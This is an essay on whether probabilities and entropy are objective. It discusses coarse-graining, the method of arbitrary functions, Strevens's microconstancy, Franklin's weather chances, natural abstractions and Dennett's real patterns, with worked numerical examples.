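Even thermodynamic entropy depends on a choice of variables, as Jaynes showed with two imaginary varieties of argon. Suppose a partition divides a one-litre box at atmospheric pressure, with one variety in each half. A chemist who can't tell them apart removes the partition and records no change in entropy. Another chemist has a membrane that lets only one variety through, and could have obtained up to 70 joules of work by mixing the gases slowly. This chemist records an increase of 0.24 joules per kelvin. Both are right about the entropy change, given the variables they can control. But anyone with the membrane can obtain the 70 joules, whatever they believe about argon.

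### Information loss in deterministic mechanics

Step 1 has a similar problem, because deterministic mechanics never erases information. The full state of a classical gas is a point in phase space, whose coordinates are the positions $q_i$ and momenta $p_i$ of all the molecules. If $H$ is the total energy, the point moves according to

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p_i}, \qquad \frac{dp_i}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q_i} .$$

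The rate at which this motion expands a small volume is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial q_i\,\partial p_i} - \frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial p_i\,\partial q_i}\right) = 0 .$$

By Liouville's theorem, a cloud of possible states can stretch into thin threads, but its volume stays the same. If $\rho$ is the probability density over phase space, the exact entropy $-\int\rho\log\rho$ depends only on how much volume has each density, so it never changes.

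Entropy can still rise for an observer who uses a coarse-graining, which treats many detailed states as the same. A simple example is the baker's map. At each step, it stretches a unit square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and stacks the right half on top of the left. Suppose a point is equally likely to start anywhere in the left half of the square. The entropy is $-\log 2$, or −0.69. After $n$ steps, the point must be in one of $2^{n-1}$ horizontal strips, each $2^{-n}$ high, with equal gaps between them. The strips still cover half the square, so the exact entropy is still −0.69.

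An observer who divides the square into an 8 × 8 grid, and knows only the probability of each cell, can distinguish the strips from the gaps for three steps. At the fourth step every cell is half full, so all cells have the same probability and the observer's entropy jumps to its maximum of 0. For a second observer with a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, the jump comes at the eleventh step, so a grid 128 times finer on each side delays the loss by only seven steps. Both observers end up with the same flat distribution.

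The loss is therefore relative to a coarse-graining, but the result hardly depends on which grid an observer chooses. An observer who used the strips as cells would lose nothing, but would need new, finer cells at every step. This raises the question of why ordinary cells are better than strange ones, which is a question about variables.

### Frequencies that come from the motion

In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, Maudlin describes a case that helps to answer Lyon. On a planet with deterministic physics, many boxes each contain a fair die, and nothing has disturbed them since the beginning of time. Someone who can't see inside would use maximum entropy to give each face a probability of one sixth. But the physics doesn't imply that a sixth of the dice show a six, and they could all show a one.

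Then an earthquake shakes the boxes. The observer still can't see inside, and the maximum entropy probabilities are still one sixth. But now there is a physical reason to expect 1,000 sixes among 6,000 dice, give or take about 30. The observer is equally ignorant in both cases, so the difference must come from the shaking.

Henri Poincaré explained how deterministic motion can do this, and Eberhard Hopf later developed the explanation, which mathematicians call the method of arbitrary functions. Suppose a wheel has 36 equal sectors, alternately red and black, each 10 degrees wide. The strength of the push determines how far the wheel turns, and so which colour stops at the pointer. Let $g$ be the density of the total rotation over many spins. One red sector and the next black one together span $w = 20$ degrees. If $g$ were constant across each such pair, the colours would come up equally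 often. If it varies, the two colours' probabilities within a pair differ by at most $w/2$ times the variation of $g$ across the pair. When $g$ rises to a single peak of height $M$ and falls again, its total variation is $2M$, so adding up all the pairs gives

$$\left|P(\text{red}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \frac{wM}{2} .$$

If a person's spins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one full turn, the bound on the error is 1.1 percentage points, and the actual error is far too small to measure. Even with a standard deviation of only 10 degrees, the chance of red stays between 49.5% and 50.5%. Doing much better takes remarkable control, such as a standard deviation of 5 degrees, which would let someone get red about 69% of the time by aiming for the middle of a red sector.

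If the red sectors were 12 degrees wide and the black ones 8, red would come up 60% of the time for almost anyone who spun the wheel. This probability depends on the wheel and hardly at all on the person's habits.

Maudlin gives a similar account of a Galton board, where a ball falls through rows of pins and bounces left or right at each. From almost every starting position, the ball plausibly goes right about half the time in the long run. If the bounces behave like independent coin tosses, then on a board with 20,000 rows, all but about one in 100 million starting positions would send the ball right between 48% and 52% of the time. "Almost every" requires some way of measuring the size of a set of starting positions, but all reasonable ways agree. This reasoning gives no probability for the bounce at the eighth pin. Maudlin accepts this because experimenters can test a probability only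 by counting many events. It shouldn't be a problem for Millidge's argument either, because step 5 is about a whole system.

To get frequencies, these accounts need to assume that the actual starting conditions vary reasonably smoothly. Determinism alone isn't enough, because a single exact starting state leads to a single outcome, and someone could release every ball from one of the rare positions that always send it to the right. The smoothness assumption is about pushes and balls, so it can be true even if no one is watching.

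Reproduction reshuffles gene variants in every generation. This can help us explain why human height follows a bell curve within each sex, without referring to what anybody knows.

### Rabbits, coins and the weather

In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, Strevens extends the method to systems whose parts strongly affect one another. Suppose each rabbit in a large population has a 25% chance of being eaten in a month, and each surviving female has two offspring on average. Of 100 rabbits, about 75 survive, and the 37 or 38 females among them have about 75 young. The population grows by half, to about 150, and we can calculate this without knowing where any rabbit or fox was.

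This calculation assumes that a rabbit's chance of dying depends only on large-scale facts, such as the number of foxes, and that the deaths are statistically independent. Both assumptions look false. A rabbit may die because it started the day near a fox, and a fox that has just eaten one rabbit may leave the next alone.

Strevens defends the first assumption by treating the probability as a property of a large class of cases, as it is for the wheel. A process is "microconstant" if the same proportion of starting conditions leads to a given outcome in every small part of their range. Any smooth distribution of starting conditions then gives the same probability, so the exact positions of the rabbits don't matter.

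To defend independence, Strevens imagines two coins that collide in mid-air. Each point on a graph represents a pair of starting speeds, and is black if the coins land the same way up and white if they don't. Without a collision, the graph looks like a chessboard. A collision that changes the speeds linearly makes the chessboard look as if seen from an angle, but it is still half black. A nonlinear collision bends the pattern, but usually leaves it nearly straight within any small area. The coins therefore match half the time, even though each affects the other.

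The forecast depends heavily on the deaths being independent. Among 1,000 rabbits, the expected number of deaths is 250, with a standard deviation of 14 if the deaths are independent. If every pair of deaths had a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because of a shared disease, the standard deviation would be 98. Strevens defends microconstancy at length in the book *Bigger than Chaos* (2003), but admits that the required condition on interactions between predators and prey "is to a great extent simply a matter of faith".

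Franklin (2025), in *(Some) Weather Probabilities are Ontic and Objective*, makes a stronger claim about weather forecasts. Edward Lorenz's simplified model of a heated fluid has two lobes, and its state circles one lobe for a while before switching unpredictably to the other. In the long run, it spends half its time in each lobe from almost any starting state, and a constant push changes these shares. The model includes friction, which shrinks volumes in phase space, so Liouville's theorem doesn't apply. Forecasters with different information about the starting state should still agree on the long-run shares, which is why Franklin calls this kind of motion an "objectification mechanism".

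Wayne Myrvold has studied the same kind of convergence but calls the results "epistemic chances", because he thinks the initial distribution may represent an observer's ignorance. Franklin attributes the initial spread to outside disturbances and quantum effects instead. David Albert and Barry Loewer trace probabilities to a uniform distribution over the possible states of the early universe. As Franklin reports, Jenann Ismael objects that a typical initial state for the whole universe wouldn't guarantee typical behaviour in any particular small part of it. An account that starts from mixing within each system avoids this objection, but it must still assume that the disturbances aren't specially arranged to produce atypical behaviour.

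Franklin also has a practical argument. Climate scientists estimate how much emissions have raised the chance of a flood, and lawyers use the estimates to seek compensation. If the chance were only a scientist's degree of belief, reading a new paper could raise it, but reading a paper can't cause a flood. This is a good reason to want probabilities that don't depend on belief, though it doesn't prove that any particular climate model provides them. The claim is limited to medium-range forecasts, because the clouds overhead are a good guide to rain in the next hour.

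### Which questions can share a summary?

Millidge defines a good abstraction relative to a set of queries and scores the answers by their leakiness, but also claims that some abstractions are good for many queries. A forum essay, *Natural Abstraction*, examines when people with different goals will want the same summary. In its setup, one person sees the state of the world and passes on one of a few labels, and another acts on the label alone.

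The statistician David Blackwell proved that one set of labels is at least as good as another for every possible goal exactly when the second can be worked out from the first, perhaps with some added randomness. So if two ways of sorting the world into five groups differ in more than the groups' names, each will be better than the other for someone's goals.

Even one person's best summary can change completely with its length. Suppose parcels go to three regions and come in four weight classes, with all twelve combinations equally common. A worker can earn €4 by sorting a parcel correctly by region or €5 by sorting it correctly by weight, but not both. If each parcel gets one of three labels, it is best to mark the region, which earns €4 per parcel. Marking weight would earn €3.75 on average, because three labels can identify only three of the four classes. With four labels, it is best to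 mark the weight, which earns €5. The weight labels reveal nothing about the region, so the best four-label summary isn't a more detailed version of the best three-label one.

But *Natural Abstraction* shows that one summary is good enough for every goal if all the goals depend on the world only through some system. This summary is the probability of each state of that system, given what the first person saw. In an insulated box of gas, mixing imposes this kind of restriction, because hardly anything except the gas's energy, volume and number of molecules helps answer questions about it an hour from now. So Millidge's two claims are compatible, but the second depends on people asking about the gas after it has mixed.

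### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

The forum post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that observers share abstractions mainly because the observers are alike. An observer with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory has less need for summaries. Even observers with the same senses and memory may need different summaries if they have different goals.

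The post illustrates this with a grid of 36 black or white pixels. One player earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the inner 4 × 4 square black. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form the concepts of top and bottom, and the second those of rim and middle.

One reply in the comments is that capable observers can overcome many such differences. People can't see radio waves but learned to detect and use them, and some deafblind people follow speech by feeling a speaker's face. An observer with very different goals could reason about the smallest details and still get correct answers, but the calculation might be exponentially longer. The prediction that reasoning will use natural abstractions therefore covers only reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient. Another reply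 is that if both players shared one grid, each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other would do.

The pixel game is a fair objection to the claim that every observer will use the same concepts, but it is a weaker objection to Millidge's argument, because the pixels don't interact and nothing scrambles them. A player can read or change any pixel at any time, so all 36 details remain available and only the player's goals determine which summary to use. By contrast, if a player gathered certain molecules in the left half of a one-litre box of still air, they would spread throughout the box within a few minutes, and the concept of "left-half molecules" would soon be useless.

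The post also suggests that an abstraction could be objective even if not everyone uses it. General relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but someone who only builds bridges has no reason to learn it.

### Changing the variables

Lyon uses an example about height to show that normality depends on the choice of variable. Suppose the heights of the men at a university are normally distributed with a mean of 175 cm. We can define a new quantity by adding 40 to every height below 175 and subtracting 40 from the rest. A man of 170 cm then gets 210, and a man of 180 cm gets 140. The new distribution has two humps with almost nothing between them.

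For anyone between 135 and 215 cm tall, applying the same rule again gives the original height. The two quantities therefore contain the same information, and every cause of one is a cause of the other. If having many causes were enough to produce a bell curve, both would have one. The new quantity is artificial, but the central limit theorem doesn't require quantities to be natural.

Two natural quantities can also conflict, in that one is normally distributed and the other is not. For objects of the same shape and density, weight is proportional to the cube of length. If the lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, the weights have a skewness of about 0.6, while a normal distribution has a skewness of 0.

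Some things do survive the change of variable. The mean and standard deviation of ordinary height still determine the whole distribution of the new quantity, even though it is no longer bell-shaped. For example, if the standard deviation of height is 7 cm, 26% of the men are between 175 and 180 cm tall, so 26% must have values below 140. Reversible relabelling also leaves the relative entropy between two distributions unchanged.

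But someone who *started* with the new quantity might never find those two numbers. Given only its mean of 175 and its standard deviation of about 35, maximum entropy with a flat measure would produce a normal curve with 53% of the men between 150 and 200, when the true figure is 3%. The method works only if the right variables are chosen first, which is the problem Frank tried to solve with scales of measurement.

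### Can physics choose the variables?

We can compare height with the artificial quantity by watching people grow. An extra centimetre of leg adds a centimetre to anyone's height. It also adds 1 to the artificial quantity, except that a man who grows from 174.5 to 175.5 cm drops from 214.5 to 135.5. Small influences therefore add up simply for height but not for the artificial quantity. We can discover this without drawing a histogram, so we avoid the circularity of choosing height because it has a bell curve and then explaining the bell curve by that choice.

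A critic could also redescribe bones, rulers and growth in artificial units. The predictions would be the same, but the laws of growth would be much more complicated. So the choice of height over an artificial variable depends on a preference for variables that make the laws simple. That preference is reasonable, and it doesn't refer to the bell curve.

Conservation laws alone don't justify choosing the energy $E$ as the quantity whose average we fix. If $E$ is conserved in an isolated gas, so is $E^2$. But fixing the average of $E^2$ instead would give a maximum entropy distribution proportional to $e^{-\lambda E^2}$, which is wrong for a gas in contact with its surroundings.

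Energy has the advantage that it adds up. Suppose two boxes of gas can exchange energy but otherwise hardly affect each other. Their energies then add, and their detailed states are nearly independent. If the probability of a state depends only on its energy, we need

$$f(E_1 + E_2) = f_1(E_1)\,f_2(E_2) .$$

If we take logarithms and move a little energy from one box to the other, the left side doesn't change, so $\log f_1$ and $\log f_2$ must have the same slope. This holds for every pair of energies, so the slope is a constant, $-\beta$, and both functions are proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$. This is the Boltzmann distribution, with the same temperature for both boxes. The argument works because the forces between molecules have a short range, so only molecules near the boundary could contribute to a shared energy. In a star cluster, gravity acts between all the stars, so the energies of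 two halves don't simply add.

Mechanics also helps to choose the measure. By Liouville's theorem, the molecules' motion preserves volume in position and momentum, so a distribution that is flat in those variables stays flat. This is not generally true if we replace momentum with its cube. The motion can preserve other measures too, such as one that gives more weight to higher energies, but if energy is the only relevant conserved quantity, these measures agree once the energy is fixed. No comparable law determines the measure for species or fortunes.

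Franklin argues that a chaotic system's motion makes some variables better choices than others, since many would show no steady statistics. The argument could become circular if researchers tried variables until one looked steady. They can avoid that by checking whether the same variable gives the same statistics in new data and from different starting conditions.

### Stability and real patterns

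Hüttemann and colleagues base their account of macro-level facts on stability. A property is stable if it stays the same while other specified things change. Stability comes in degrees, unlike emergence as it is usually defined. Stability also depends on scale. In their simulated magnet, the average of all 262,144 spins barely changed, while the average of a block of 27 spins fluctuated widely.

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued that if microscopic details are irrelevant to some large-scale behaviour, the parts can't determine or explain it. Hüttemann and colleagues disagree. They point out that 13 + 11 and 10 + 14 both equal 24, but in each case the two numbers determine the sum. Similarly, many arrangements of molecules can produce the same pressure, and each arrangement determines it. They conclude that macro-level properties are distinct from micro-level ones but depend on them,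 and that physicists can explain the stability of macro-level properties from the parts. They add that such an explanation may not be the best one available.

This makes temperature objective in a useful sense, but it doesn't establish how many such properties there are. Daniel Dennett addressed that question in *Real Patterns* (1991). One of his examples is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form a series of bars, with some dots flipped at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are flipped, someone could instead send a short description of the bars and use about 73 more bits to list the flipped dots. With 10% flipped, that list would take about 420 bits, and with 50% flipped there would be no saving. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found it.

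The temperature of a gas passes this test. Someone who recorded every molecule's velocity with a code designed for a gas twice as hot would waste about 0.4 bits per molecule, or $10^{22}$ bits for a litre of air. But Dennett's test can allow more than one answer. One person might describe a picture with a simple pattern and many exceptions, and another with a complicated pattern and few exceptions. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which was right.

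Recent philosophers have added stricter conditions. On the account that Franklin developed with Katie Robertson, a large-scale entity is real if it takes part in new kinds of regularity that make the lower-level details unnecessary. The second condition is Robertson's idea of conditional irrelevance. For a large-scale description $B$, lower-level details $L$ and a later event $A$, it requires that

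$$P(A \mid B, L) \approx P(A \mid B) .$$

For a bouncing ball, $B$ could be its height, spin and other large-scale properties, $L$ the exact positions of its particles, and $A$ the height of the next bounce. Franklin accepts that the answer depends on the level of description. Asking for "the" probability of rain makes little sense without saying which variables define the case. But once someone has chosen the variables, whether the approximation holds is a fact about the world.

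We can check these conditions for quantities that don't come from a conservation law. Suppose an economist finds that large fortunes follow a power law with a certain exponent. A good fit in one year doesn't show that the exponent is a stable fact about the economy. Better evidence would be that the exponent stayed the same as different people became rich, and that knowing who owned which fortune did little to improve forecasts of the overall distribution.
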